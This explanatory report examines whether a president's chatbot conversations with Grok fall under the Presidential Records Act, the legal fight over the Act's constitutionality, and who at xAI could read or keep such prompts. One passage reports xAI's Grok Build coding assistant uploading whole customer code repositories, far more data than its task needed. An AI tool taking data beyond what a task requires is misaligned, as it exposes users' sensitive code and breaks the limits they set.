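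The narrow approach has drawn criticism even when applied to agencies. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) warn in *Federal Employees' AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that agencies effectively shield their decisions from oversight when they fail to create records of their AI interactions. The objection is persuasive because, if a conversation becomes a record only after an official saves it, an official can avoid making a record by closing the window without saving.

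The Archives has a practical reason for caution, however. Officials may soon ask chatbots hundreds of small questions a day, much as they already use search engines, and keeping them all would make the important ones hard to find. Congress could reasonably exempt routine prompts from the Presidential Records Act, but it has not done so.

### Four kinds of conversation

The table applies the Act to four situations. It assumes that the conversation concerns official business in the first three.

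| Situation | Who created the record | Who holds it | What the White House must keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump types a question on a White House device | Trump created the prompt and received the output | The chatbot company, and the White House if its systems captured the text | Both the prompt and the output |
| Trump speaks to Grok on Musk's phone or account | Trump, if the app saved his words; Musk, if he typed for Trump | Musk and xAI, if the app saved anything | A copy of saved material that Trump created or received, and a note if the exchange was significant |
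| An aide drafts a memo with ChatGPT on a personal account | The aide | OpenAI and the aide; the White House once the aide sends the memo | The memo, and probably the prompts and drafts |
| Trump asks about his legacy for private interest | Trump | The company or the account holder | Nothing, if the exchange is purely private |

The main difficulty with a White House device is technical. According to The Washington Times (2026), an official named Eisenhauer said that the White House's systems automatically save every email and file created on them, as well as text messages on government phones, and that employees cannot delete those messages. But a chatbot conversation in a web browser may exist only on the chatbot company's computers, so someone would have to export it or set up a system to capture it.

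Experience with email suggests that asking staff to save chatbot conversations by hand would fail. In *Declaration of Jason R. Baron* (2026), Jason Baron, the National Archives' director of litigation for 13 years, recalls that agencies once told employees to print important emails or drag them into folders, and that compliance was minimal. The Archives then encouraged agencies to save senior officials' email automatically, and more than 250 agency components have adopted that policy.

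A conversation on Musk's phone is the hardest case, and it may be the closest to what happened in December, since TIME did not report whose device or account was used. If Trump spoke to Grok and the app saved a transcript or recording, he created an electronic record. If Musk, who had left the government by then, typed the question, Trump did not create the prompt. Trump may still have received the answer, but glancing at the screen or hearing someone read it out is a weak basis for calling it a record he received.

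If the app saved nothing, there would be no prompt or output to keep. Baron, who supports the groups suing the White House, says he knows of no official who has ever read the Act as requiring staff to document every phone call, meeting or informal talk. He treats text messages differently because they are already written down. By the same reasoning, a spoken exchange with a chatbot is a record if the app turns it into text, and otherwise resembles an ordinary conversation.

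The duty to document could still apply to that conversation. Baron cites 1995 guidance in which the Archives told agencies to document conversations and meetings about significant business. The guidance was for agencies, and the Archives no longer treats it as current, but a discussion of capturing a foreign president would surely have met the standard. If the official who spoke to TIME took notes at the meeting for work, those notes would be a presidential record.

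The aide's conversation is easier to classify. The Act has no exception for drafts, so the prompts and rejected versions probably count as records along with the finished memo. Using a personal account does not change this. The Indiana Archives and Records Administration's *Artificial Intelligence and Records Management* similarly tells state employees that AI conversations in the course of their jobs are public records whichever account they use. If the aide worked for the Office of Management and Budget, the federal guidance might allow the agency to discard the prompts, but an aide in the White House Office would have to keep them.

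Questions about a president's legacy can be private or official. If Trump asked out of curiosity whether historians would rank him above Ronald Reagan, the exchange looks like a personal record. If he asked which policies would most improve his ranking, and meant to use the answer, the exchange would relate to his duties. The December conversation probably contained both kinds. The Act covers any "reasonably segregable portion" of a document, so the White House could treat the private questions as personal but would still have to keep the one about Venezuela.

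Trump himself would decide which of his chatbot conversations are personal and which are presidential records, and a court would be unlikely to overrule him. Bill Clinton recorded long conversations about his presidency with the historian Taylor Branch, kept the tapes in a sock drawer and treated them as personal. The conservative group Judicial Watch sued to have the National Archives reclassify them as presidential records, and a federal judge dismissed the case in 2012. Hours of talk with Grok about a president's legacy would resemble those tapes. Trump publicly cited the ruling in 2023 to defend keeping government documents after his first term.

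### What courts have been willing to enforce

Lawsuits over White House electronic records began at the end of the Reagan administration, when researchers and advocacy groups feared that officials would erase material from the computer system. In *Armstrong v. Bush* (1991), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the Presidential Records Act prevents judges from reviewing a president's recordkeeping practices and decisions. The court reasoned that Congress had tried to keep outsiders from interfering in the president's daily work.

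The case returned to the court as *Armstrong v. Executive Office of the President* (1993). This time the judges ruled that they could review White House guidelines on what counts as a presidential record. Otherwise the White House could label agency documents as presidential and keep them from the public for years. They also ruled, under the Federal Records Act, that printing an email was not enough if the paper left out details such as who received it and when. That reasoning would be useful for chatbots too, because a printed answer from Grok means little without the prompt, the date and the chatbot version.

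Disappearing messages raised the same problem in Trump's first term. In January 2017 the press reported that White House staff were using apps that erase messages after the recipient reads them. The next month, the White House counsel banned the apps for official work and told staff to send screenshots of any official messages to their government email. The watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington sued anyway. In 2018 the trial judge in *Citizens for Responsibility & Ethics in Wash. v. Trump* wrote that using such apps for official business "would almost certainly run afoul" of the Presidential Records Act, but dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had no valid way to sue over the practice.

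The appeals court upheld the dismissal. In *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. Trump* (2019), Judge David Tatel reasoned that the White House had a written policy that met the Act's requirements, and that judges had no power to check whether staff followed it from day to day. In 2020, another judge dismissed a suit of the same name, which alleged that the White House had failed to create and keep records, including of Trump's meetings with foreign leaders.

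Under these rulings, a lawsuit demanding proof that Trump saved his conversation with Grok would very probably fail. A challenge to a written policy that exempted all chatbot conversations would have a better chance. The Freedom of the Press Foundation reads the 1993 ruling as allowing courts to decide whether White House guidelines comply with the Act. In 2019, CREW made a similar argument about exempting a whole class of records, but Tatel found it unnecessary to decide the point. The White House could avoid such a challenge by adopting a sensible chatbot policy, even if the president ignored it.

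In their brief defending the Act, Peterson and colleagues argue that it places little burden on presidents because they keep ultimate control of their records. That control also makes Raskin and Garcia's demand difficult to enforce. The National Archives advises the White House on records only when asked, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the president has "a high degree of discretion" over what to preserve.

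Under a separate criminal law, anyone who "willfully and unlawfully" conceals or destroys government records faces up to three years in prison. The Archivist would need the Justice Department's cooperation to investigate a suspected violation. Agency heads are supposed to alert the Archivist when records go missing. The Congressional Research Service writes that, for presidential records, this responsibility would fall to the president.

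## Does the records law still bind this White House?

The Presidential Records Act still binds White House staff because a federal judge ordered them to follow it starting May 26, 2026. The order does not cover Trump or Vice President JD Vance, but the Act still applies to them unless the courts strike it down. The administration argues that the Act is unconstitutional and that a president's papers belong to him. If so, Raskin and Garcia are wrong to call the chatbot conversations the property of the United States. An appeals court heard the case on October 16, twelve days before the date on their letter.

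### The Justice Department's case against the Act

The Office of Legal Counsel advises the president and federal agencies on what the law allows. Its opinions bind the executive branch by custom but do not bind Congress or the courts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping* (2026). White House Counsel David Warrington asked the office whether the Presidential Records Act was constitutional. On April 1, T. Elliot Gaiser, who heads the office, answered in *Constitutionality of the Presidential Records Act* (2026) that the whole Act is invalid and that Trump "need not further comply with its dictates."

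Gaiser begins with the nearly two centuries in which there was no law like this one, and treats them as evidence that Congress has no power to pass it. Courts give weight to long practice in disputes between Congress and the president. A 1789 law on government records covered the Treasury and War departments but not the president. In 1792 George Washington's cabinet agreed that Congress could ask the president for papers, but that he could withhold any whose release would harm the public. Later presidents often refused such requests. They also took their papers with them when they left office, and Congress sometimes paid large sums to buy the papers.

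He then considers the powers that might support the Act and rejects each of them:

- **Oversight.** Congress can demand information that helps it write laws. But in *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), a dispute over House subpoenas for Trump's financial records, the Supreme Court required Congress to justify such demands in detail when they concern the president. The Records Act covers almost all of a president's official work, permanently, whether or not Congress is considering a bill.
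- **Preservation.** Congress may be able to stop the destruction of papers it has properly requested. Gaiser argues that it cannot make presidents keep everything in case something later proves useful.
- **Control of agencies.** Congress creates departments and can abolish them, so it may also regulate their files. The Constitution created the presidency.
- **Spending.** Congress pays for the White House's computers. If that gave it control over what people write on them, Gaiser argues, it could use its budget to run the other two branches.
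- **Helping the president do his job.** Congress can pass laws that are "necessary and proper" for carrying out the president's powers, but Gaiser argues that this one restricts him instead.

Gaiser's comparison to the Supreme Court is the hardest of his arguments for the Act's defenders to answer. He asks why Congress, if it can claim a president's papers, could not pass a similar law for the justices' papers. Judges have reason to take that possibility seriously, since such a law could cover their own papers.

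Gaiser also argues that the Act intrudes on the president's independence. He says advisers may avoid giving unpopular advice if they expect the public to read it one day, and recordkeeping takes up a small staff's time. In his view, the Act covers decisions that Congress has no power to control, such as pardons. He includes diplomacy and national defense among these, but concedes that they often border on matters Congress can regulate. By his reasoning, Congress would have an especially weak claim to a record of a question about capturing a foreign president.

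He acknowledges that the Act leaves the president a good deal of discretion and lets him claim executive privilege, the right to keep advice confidential. But he argues that small intrusions matter because each one a president tolerates makes the next seem normal.

### How the opinion treats the Nixon ruling

In *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld the law that put Richard Nixon's tapes and papers under government control. The justices found that the law did not unduly disrupt the executive branch, because its officials would hold the materials and presidents could still claim privilege. They also wrote that Congress could fix the "hit-or-miss approach" of earlier efforts to preserve presidential papers.

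Gaiser first tries to distinguish the case. The earlier law covered one former president's existing papers, at a time when prosecutors needed them and Nixon had an agreement that allowed him to have tapes destroyed. The Records Act covers every later president, even without any suspicion of wrongdoing. Nixon also did not argue that Congress lacked the power to pass the law, so the justices did not have to decide the question Gaiser mainly relies on.

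He also argues that the justices were wrong. They drew on laws about agency records, which he considers a poor guide to the presidency, and he thinks they paid too little attention to a president's interest in running his office without interference. He argues that this interest is separate from confidentiality and so is not protected by executive privilege.

Not all the differences between the two laws help the government. Nixon lost control of papers he already had, whereas later presidents took office knowing the rule. Christopher Fonzone, who led the Office of Legal Counsel under President Biden, adds in Just Security's *The Presidential Records Act is Constitutional* that Gaiser's reasoning would make Congress wait for evidence that a president was destroying records, by which time it might be too late to save them.

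Gaiser's office had also taken the opposite view in 1978, when one of its lawyers told Congress that declaring a president's official papers public property was "not subject to serious challenge." Gaiser replies in a footnote that this advice was a passing remark and that later legal developments have undermined it. Fonzone notes that the office published at least three opinions on the Act between 2004 and 2021 without questioning its constitutionality.

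*Mazars* is a weak basis for rejecting the Act, because that case was about what Congress can obtain for itself. As the Congressional Research Service notes, the Records Act gives Congress no right to see a sitting president's records. A committee can seek a former president's records from the National Archives, but the former president can still claim privilege. If a court struck down that provision, a clause in the Act would preserve the rest.

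The most serious omission from Gaiser's opinion is the Constitution's Property Clause, which lets Congress make rules for federal property. The Congressional Research Service describes the clause as possibly the strongest basis for the Act.

### The April 2 guidance

The day after Gaiser issued his opinion, Warrington sent new instructions to staff in the Executive Office of the President. Although the administration no longer considered itself bound by the Act, his general rule was that staff "should preserve any material related to the performance of their duties," whatever its medium, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026).

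The specific rules dealt mainly with paper, email, computer files and text messages. Staff could not permanently delete emails or anything saved on an office laptop or the office network. They had to keep a text message only if it was the sole record of a decision or government action, or contained information not available elsewhere. Warrington encouraged them to copy such information into an email or memo. The guidance, which the White House (2026) filed in court, also told staff to avoid using personal devices for government business "whenever possible," because litigants or Congress might otherwise seek to examine those devices.

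These rules were looser than those from Trump's first term. The 2017 policy required staff to forward official messages on personal accounts to a White House system within 20 days, and warned that intentional violations could bring criminal penalties, according to the Daily Herald. A White House official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that staff had been told to do all their work on work devices, and that an approved version of Signal saved their messages.

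The court's account of the guidance mentions no rule specific to chatbots. Under the general rule, an aide who asked Claude about tariffs for a briefing should have saved the conversation, because it related to the aide's duties. But an aide could also have reasoned that a chatbot conversation was more like a text message, and so copied the useful part of the answer into a memo and deleted the rest. The memo would not show how the aide phrased the question or what the chatbot got wrong. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, raised a similar objection about texts. He told the Inquirer that replacing screenshots with memos "is a great way to rewrite history."

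Warrington addressed the guidance only to staff, so it did not cover Trump's own conversations with a chatbot. At a hearing in May, the government's lawyers conceded that records Trump created on a personal device would typically have historical value and that White House systems would not automatically save them. They also could not promise that he would notify the Archivist before disposing of records. If Trump had used Grok on his own phone that spring, neither the guidance nor the White House's automatic archiving would have protected the conversation.

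### The two lawsuits

The American Historical Association and the watchdog group American Oversight sued on April 6. They argue in *AHA v. Trump* (2026) that the administration violated the separation of powers by rejecting both a law passed by Congress and a Supreme Court decision. They asked the court to declare the Act constitutional, order officials to follow it, and make them report any known instances in which Trump failed to keep presidential records.

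Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) and the Freedom of the Press Foundation filed a similar suit on April 24. Judge John D. Bates, an appointee of President George W. Bush, heard the two cases together on May 13.

Bates rejected the government's argument that the guidance was consistent with the Act's preservation requirements and therefore had not harmed the groups. He found a substantial risk that the White House would lose messages on personal devices, records created by Trump or Vance, and records that Trump decided to discard. He reasoned that almost no texts would survive, because the guidance would let staff delete them after copying any unique information into a memo.

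The government's lawyers also relied on *Armstrong v. Bush*, the 1991 ruling that keeps judges from reviewing a president's recordkeeping under the Act. That defense had helped the White House in earlier cases. But the administration had declared the Act void, and its lawyers had told Bates twice that Warrington's guidance rested on the president's own constitutional authority. Bates ruled that the defense did not apply to officials who said they were not acting under the Act.

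### Why Bates found the Act likely constitutional

Bates ruled on May 20 that the groups would probably win. He relied on Congress's powers under the Property Clause and the Necessary and Proper Clause, and wrote that Gaiser's opinion mentioned neither. He was right about the first but a little unfair about the second, since Gaiser spent about a page on whether it allows Congress to help the president carry out his powers.

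The Property Clause covers "the Territory or other Property belonging to the United States." The government's lawyers argued in writing that "other Property" should mean something similar to land, and that nobody in the founding era would have expected it to include a president's papers. Bates answered that the Supreme Court had already applied the clause to electricity from a federal dam and to wild animals on federal land. The lawyers had conceded that the federal government owns the White House's paper and computers and the records of agencies outside the Executive Office.

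The harder question is how Congress could claim papers that presidents had long owned. In 1992 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that Nixon's papers had been his property when Congress took control of them, and in 2000 the government agreed to pay his estate $18 million. Bates reasoned that the government generally owns the work its officials produce, and that Congress could claim that ownership for future presidents' papers even though it had not done so before. Because the 1978 law applied only to later presidents, they never owned their official records. He added that even if Trump did own his papers, Congress could take them for public use if the government paid for them.

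This is probably the part of the ruling most open to challenge, because Gaiser has strong historical evidence that everyone once treated the papers as private. But that history shows what the rule was before Congress changed it, and is weaker evidence that Congress could not change it. Bates's reasoning depends on who did the work and why, so it would also cover an official prompt that Trump typed on Musk's phone. The government's ownership of White House computers would be irrelevant in that case.

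The Necessary and Proper Clause lets Congress pass laws to help carry out its own powers and those of the rest of the government. Bates cited an 1882 Supreme Court decision upholding a law that barred executive branch employees from giving one another money for political purposes. He saw the Records Act as a similar rule that encourages honest and efficient government and also helps later presidents understand what their predecessors did. Fonzone gives the example of foreign leaders who stay in power for decades. A president dealing with Fidel Castro's Cuba would have had good reason to consult the records of several earlier administrations.

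Bates also found that the Act places little burden on the president:

- Trump controls his records while he is in office, and he can extend the five-year wait for public requests to 12 years for some of them, including confidential advice.
- The government produced no evidence of how much time or money compliance takes, and its lawyers could not name a case in which the work of carrying out a valid law had violated the separation of powers.
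- Presidents had followed the Act for almost 50 years, including Trump in his first term, and Warrington's guidance imposed many of the same tasks voluntarily.

The last point is more persuasive about workload than about candor, since advisers can be reluctant to write something down even if no one has measured the effect. On the comparison with the Supreme Court, Bates said only that a law on the justices' papers would need its own analysis, because judges have life tenure and the justices decide cases as a group.

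### What the order requires

The preliminary injunction requires the officials and offices it covers to comply with the Act and bars them from relying on Gaiser's opinion or Warrington's guidance. It covers the White House Office, the vice president's office and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Officials Must Comply with Presidential Records Act*. It took effect at 9 a.m. on May 26, CBS News reported. Roll Call's *Judge rules that Trump cannot ignore Presidential Records Act* (2026) notes that staff must preserve records even on personal devices, and CREW says this includes Signal messages. Because Bates ordered compliance with the whole Act, his order also covers any chatbot conversation that qualifies as a presidential record.

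Bates left Trump out of the order because courts generally cannot tell a president how to perform his official duties. He did not decide whether he could issue an order against Vance, since orders against Vance's staff would achieve most of what the groups wanted. He also excluded the National Archives and the Justice Department because the groups had not shown that either was harming them.

He also refused to make officials report when they knew Trump had destroyed or failed to keep records, calling the request "unadministrable and overly intrusive." The order therefore would not require an aide who watched Trump delete a conversation with Grok to tell the court.

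But the order does cover records that Trump creates and then gives to his staff. If he sends an aide a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about official business, the aide must keep it.

### Three Grok sessions

Suppose Trump asks Grok about a planned military operation on his own phone while alone. The Act requires him to keep the conversation, but no court has ordered him to. If he never shares it, his staff may have nothing to preserve. If he used a White House device instead, staff would have to keep any copy their systems captured. They would also have to keep any printout he left for filing.

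The order offers the least protection if Trump is alone with Musk and uses Musk's account. Musk is not a defendant or a member of the White House staff, and the order does not require xAI to keep anything. Trump may not have a copy to pass on. But if Musk later emails the conversation to a White House aide, the aide has received a record and must keep it.

A record is more likely to survive if aides are in the room, but an aide who only hears Grok's answer has no document to preserve. An aide who types the prompt for Trump, photographs the screen or writes a summary for work has created a record, and the order requires the aide to keep it. Staff could get around the order by making sure that Trump does all the typing and nobody takes notes. A court would struggle to stop them, because the Act makes the president responsible for documenting his own decisions.

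The December 2025 meeting seems to have combined the last two situations, since TIME reported that Musk and at least one official attended. It took place more than three months before Gaiser's opinion. According to Bates, the White House was still following the Act at the time, so nobody can cite the opinion as the reason for not saving the conversation then.

The date doesn't settle whether Trump had a legal duty to save it, because if Gaiser is right, the Act was already invalid in December. It matters more in practice whether a copy survived until May 26, when the order took effect. Staff who still had one that morning must keep it.

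### The appeal

White House lawyers told the court on May 28 that they were complying, and the government appealed on June 2. On June 30 Bates paused the rest of the historians' case until the appeal, including any request to the Supreme Court, is over, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Historical Association v. Trump*. He accepted that collecting evidence from the White House in the meantime could intrude on sensitive operations. The injunction remained in force, and the groups can still ask him to enforce it.

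The government filed its brief in the appeal, No. 26-5185, on July 13. It mainly claims that papers created in the White House belong to Trump, as NPR's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026) reported on the morning of the argument. Michael Edney, a conservative lawyer, told NPR that the case was one of many attempts to cut back laws passed after Watergate. Supporters of these attempts think Congress overreacted to Nixon and weakened every president who followed him.

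In late August, 106 members of Congress, 25 former senior national security officials and seven former National Archives officials filed separate briefs on the other side, according to American Oversight's *Lawmakers, National Security Veterans, and Former U.S. Archivists Urge Appeals Court* (2026). The *Brief of 106 Members of Congress as Amici Curiae* (2026) and the *Brief for Former Senior National Security Officials as Amici Curiae* (2026) both ask the court to uphold Bates's order. The archivists' brief, by Peterson and colleagues, carries particular weight on the question of burden because several signers had run the agency that receives the records.

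Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* reports that the judges at the October 16 argument pressed the government's lawyer to say where the president's authority over his work documents would end. Raw Story's *Judge rips Trump DOJ lawyer to his face over ‘sad’ push* (2026) reports that one judge called the government's position "sad," and it cites a New York Times report that the panel seemed deeply doubtful. These accounts suggest that the government will probably lose at this stage, although judges sometimes direct their sharpest questions at the side they end up supporting.

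The appeals court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. The trial court's docket showed no decision as of November 16, and no news of one had emerged since. The losing side can ask the Supreme Court to take the case. The Court's conservative majority has been sympathetic to claims of presidential power, so a government defeat on appeal may not be final.

The appeals judges could also rule for the government by finding that the groups had no right to sue, without deciding whether the Act is constitutional. The injunction would then end, but the Act would remain law. The White House could return to Warrington's guidance, which gives staff a general rule to save work material but gives Trump no instructions. Even Gaiser accepts that a proper subpoena from Congress might temporarily prevent the White House from destroying the records it covers, but Raskin and Garcia could not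 issue one when they wrote their letter.

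## Who can see what the White House types into a chatbot?

Some employees of the chatbot company can read a conversation, and so can anyone who can open the user's account. A court can order the company to hand over whatever it has stored. Versions for businesses and government agencies usually have tighter limits, but it is not public which version of Grok Trump used in December 2025.

Trump very probably did not use a version of Grok approved for classified information. xAI agreed to let the military use Grok in classified systems only in February 2026, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). Until then, Claude was the only model available in those systems.

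### From the phone to xAI's computers

The Grok app sends each prompt over the internet to xAI's computers, which need it in readable form to produce an answer. xAI normally stores the conversation in the history of the account used. If Trump spoke to Grok on Musk's phone, the conversation would be in Musk's history, where Musk could reread it or create a link to share it.

The published rules closest in time to the December meeting are in a consumer FAQ that xAI (2025) posted in May of that year. The company told users that a limited number of authorized employees could review their conversations, for example to improve the model or investigate misuse. It also advised them not to include "any personal or sensitive information" in their questions.

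xAI set no fixed limit on how long it kept an ordinary conversation. If a user deleted one, xAI would remove it within 30 days unless it needed the text for safety, security or legal reasons, or had separated it from the user's identity. The same limit applied to Private Chat, a setting that keeps a conversation out of the user's history. xAI may therefore still have had the December conversation when Raskin and Garcia wrote their letter ten months later. If Trump or Musk had turned on Private Chat, xAI would normally have deleted it by the end of January 2026.

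The company could also use conversations to train its models. Users could turn this off, but people in the United States who used Grok without logging in might not have that choice. A model can occasionally repeat text from its training data to a stranger, though this is very unlikely for a short question that appears once. The more serious risk is that an employee reviewing a conversation might recognize who was asking.

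xAI's current consumer terms are dated October 27, 2026, the day before the date on the House Democrats' letter. They carry the business's new name, SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI. Under SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), users own their prompts and outputs but give the company a permanent right to use them for any purpose, including publishing them. They can still opt out of training. The company may also use the material to comply with requests from courts, law enforcement and other government bodies.

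xAI therefore claims no ownership that would conflict with Raskin and Garcia's view that official prompts belong to the United States. But its permanent right to use and publish them fits badly with a law that gives the president control of his records while he is in office.

Under the same terms, the company owns technical data about each user's device and activity, and can share its analysis of that data with outside firms. Someone who logs in through X also lets the company import their profile, location information and earlier Grok conversations from X. Conversations with Grok on X itself come under X's separate terms.

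It is less clear which outside firms can see the prompts. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* quotes a part of xAI's privacy policy that allows the company to disclose information to contractors and related companies. That part appears to concern feedback, such as a thumbs-up rating, so it is only weak evidence of how xAI treats conversations.

Users can't always tell how much data they are sending. In July 2026 a security researcher found that Grok Build, xAI's coding assistant, was uploading customers' entire code repositories to storage xAI controlled. In one test it uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task that required 192 kilobytes, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). Musk promised to delete everything, but it was unclear how customers could check. Grok Build is a different product from the chatbot, so this is weak evidence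 about what happened to Trump's prompts.

### Consumer, business and government versions

xAI offers businesses stricter terms than it offers the public, as SpaceXSI's *Enterprise FAQs* explain.

| | Consumer version | Business version |
|---|---|---|
| Training on prompts and outputs | Yes, unless the user opts out | No, unless the customer agrees |
| Deletion | Within 30 days after the user deletes a conversation or uses Private Chat | Automatic within 30 days, with some exceptions |
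| Review by employees | For several purposes, including improving the product | Only when legally required, such as in an investigation of misuse |

The business version of Grok keeps conversations more private but makes official records easier to lose. If the White House used it on the standard terms, staff would have to save each official conversation within 30 days, because xAI might delete its copy after that. A consumer account with its history turned on might preserve more of what the Presidential Records Act covers, while exposing it to more people.

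Government contracts can set their own terms. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon's version of ChatGPT keeps data within its own environment and does not use it to train OpenAI's models. Fortune did not report equivalent terms for Grok. In a July 2026 letter, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails" for its AI systems.

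Switching to another company's consumer chatbot would not have solved the problem. Six leading US developers use customers' conversations to improve their models, and only some let customers opt out, according to Stanford's AI research institute, HAI. Jennifer King, who led the study, cited ChatGPT and Google's Gemini as examples of chatbots that may collect sensitive information for training. A policy that OpenAI (2025) published in December also lets the company disclose user data to government agencies without a court order if it believes someone is in danger of death or serious injury.

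Even a business contract doesn't always stop a chatbot company from storing data. Axios reported that when Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, it began keeping users' data for 30 days for safety work, although several business customers had agreements that it would keep none. Grok differs from other chatbots mainly in its owner's ties to the government.

### What the government has bought

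Federal agencies had several ways to get Grok by the time of the letter, but some of them did not exist when Trump and Musk met.

- **July 2025:** xAI announced a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, the subject of Mathews's *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* (2025).
- **August 2025:** The General Services Administration (GSA) approved ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for agencies, but not Grok. The White House then told the agency's leaders to add it, according to documents obtained by Wired and described in Engadget's *The White House reportedly ordered xAI's Grok to be approved*.
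- **September 25, 2025:** GSA (2025) announced that any federal agency could have Grok for 42 cents until March 2027.
- **December 2025:** The Pentagon agreed to add Grok to GenAI.mil, its platform for AI tools. It planned to begin in early 2026, according to the Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*, which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.
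- **May 1, 2026:** The Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including SpaceX, to put their AI on classified networks.
- **August 31, 2026:** The Department of War launched Grok for Government on GenAI.mil.

At the time of the December meeting, the White House may have been able to get a government version of Grok through the GSA agreement, but no public evidence shows that it did. The consumer version seems more likely, since Trump was chatting for hours with Grok's owner beside him, but this is a guess.

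A government version is not necessarily approved for classified information. The Pentagon cleared the version of Grok on GenAI.mil for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified material, known as controlled unclassified information. Gemini for Government has the same clearance there. According to DW, the May agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7, the Pentagon's classified networks.

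Civilian agencies rely on the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) to review the security of cloud services. xAI is seeking FedRAMP's High authorization, which is meant for the government's most sensitive unclassified work. The company must meet more than 400 security requirements and pass an outside assessment, and the process could take a couple of years, according to FedScoop's *Grok-maker xAI gets USDA backing in pursuit of FedRAMP High authorization*. An entry in the public FedRAMP listing that appears to be xAI's shows an application in process since April 10, 2026, and no authorizations. Later that month, OpenAI (2026) announced that the business version of ChatGPT had received the lower, Moderate authorization.

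Agencies have been able to use Grok without FedRAMP approval because AI tools do not always need it. GSA described subscriptions that follow FedRAMP's standards as an upgrade, which suggests that the 42-cent offer did not include them. An Energy Department laboratory is testing Grok for research and drafting documents. The Office of Personnel Management added Grok to its public list of AI tools and removed Claude after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, according to FedScoop's *OPM drops Claude, adds Grok and Codex to AI use disclosure*.

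The Defense Department has bought Grok, but a Pentagon source quoted by MyJoyOnline said many staff preferred other companies' tools. The source also said researchers at the department's advanced projects agency generally did not use Grok.

### The White House's own rules

The White House does not appear to have published a list of the chatbots its staff may use, or any rules for using them. Its Office of Management and Budget issued two AI policies in April 2025, but they cover federal agencies, according to the White House's *White House Releases New Policies on Federal Agency AI Use and Procurement* (2025). The office also directed the government not to use Anthropic's products. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that by late April 2026, White House officials were discussing guidance that could reverse that directive.

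The Senate has been more open. Its chief information officer approved Microsoft Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT for work with Senate data, in a memo that 404 Media published. The White House could answer several of Raskin and Garcia's questions with a similar memo, without disclosing any prompts.

The White House also hasn't said whether Trump's phone can run the consumer version of Grok, whether it has a contract with xAI, or whether anyone monitors what staff type. Reports of the December meeting don't specify which device and account were used, or the account's privacy settings. Without those details, outsiders can't tell who was able to read the conversation.

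### What the question about Maduro could reveal

The question of how Venezuelans would react to Maduro's capture was sensitive only because the president was asking it. The same question from a student would have been worthless to a spy, so the risk depended on whether someone reading it could tell who had asked.

xAI would probably have had little trouble identifying him. The account may have been in his name or Musk's, and hours of questions about Trump's presidency and legacy would be a strong clue in any case. An employee who read the whole conversation would also have seen the question about Maduro next to whatever Trump asked before and after it. A follow-up about the Venezuelan army or the best time of year would have revealed much more, although TIME reported no such question.

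The questions about his legacy could also be useful to a foreign government. Diplomats and intelligence officers try to learn what a leader worries about and what kind of praise he responds to. Hours of his private questions would be an unusually good source for this, even if none contained a government secret.

By the standard Trump and Rubio applied when they kept the plan from Congress, the Maduro question was too sensitive to send to a private company. But the danger was limited, because Maduro already had reason to fear for his safety after months of American attacks on boats, and the question would not have revealed when or how the Americans might come.

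### Why officials can't put classified information in a consumer chatbot

The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, oversees how agencies protect classified information. Its notice of March 30, 2026 prohibits agency staff from entering classified information into an AI system connected to the internet or to infrastructure outside the agency's control, unless the government has approved that system for classified information (ISOO, 2026). It also restricts controlled unclassified information. The consumer version of Grok is connected to the internet and runs on a company's computers.

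The government has to know who can see its secrets. It normally requires anyone who sees one to have a security clearance and to need the information for their work. It cannot check this for every employee or contractor of a chatbot company, and it cannot easily confirm that the company has deleted the information.

The government classifies information regardless of how it is worded, so an official can break the rule without copying from a classified document. Under the executive order on classified information, officials can also classify a combination of harmless facts if together they reveal something new. The plan to capture Maduro was almost certainly classified, so an aide who typed Trump's question into consumer Grok could have disclosed classified information.

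The same is not clearly true of Trump. ISOO wrote its notice for agency staff and did not mention the president, who has broad authority to decide who may see classified information. The notice also came three months after the meeting, although it applies older rules. If Trump typed the question himself, he may not have broken any secrecy rule, but the risk that someone at the company would read it was the same.

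### Testing the letter's security examples

Raskin and Garcia warn about "unsecured, privately operated AI systems." Private companies operate nearly all the chatbots the government uses, including those on classified networks, so the lawmakers' concern depends on whether the systems are unsecured. To support it, they cite Defense Secretary Hegseth's messages, a soldier's bets and Musk's business in China. None of these is direct evidence about chatbots, though some are more relevant than others.

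Hegseth's messages about coming strikes are the weakest comparison. He used Signal, which encrypts messages so that the company running it cannot read them, but he chose the wrong recipients. A chatbot conversation may involve no other person, and the main risk is the company that runs the chatbot. Hegseth's case does show that a senior official used an ordinary app for sensitive work when secure systems were available.

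The case of the soldier accused of betting on Maduro's removal is more useful, although Raskin and Garcia treat the charges as proven. His access came from his job, but the case suggests that advance knowledge of the operation was worth a lot of money. An xAI employee who read Trump's question could have placed a similar bet without knowing anything about how the military would carry out the raid.

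Musk's interests in China are the most relevant here because he owns the chatbot. Tesla made more than half of its worldwide vehicle deliveries in China in 2025, according to a Newsweek article quoted in the letter that House Judiciary Committee Democrats posted. China's government could pressure him through that business. But Musk was reportedly in the room in December, so he could have heard the question about Maduro even if Grok had stored nothing.

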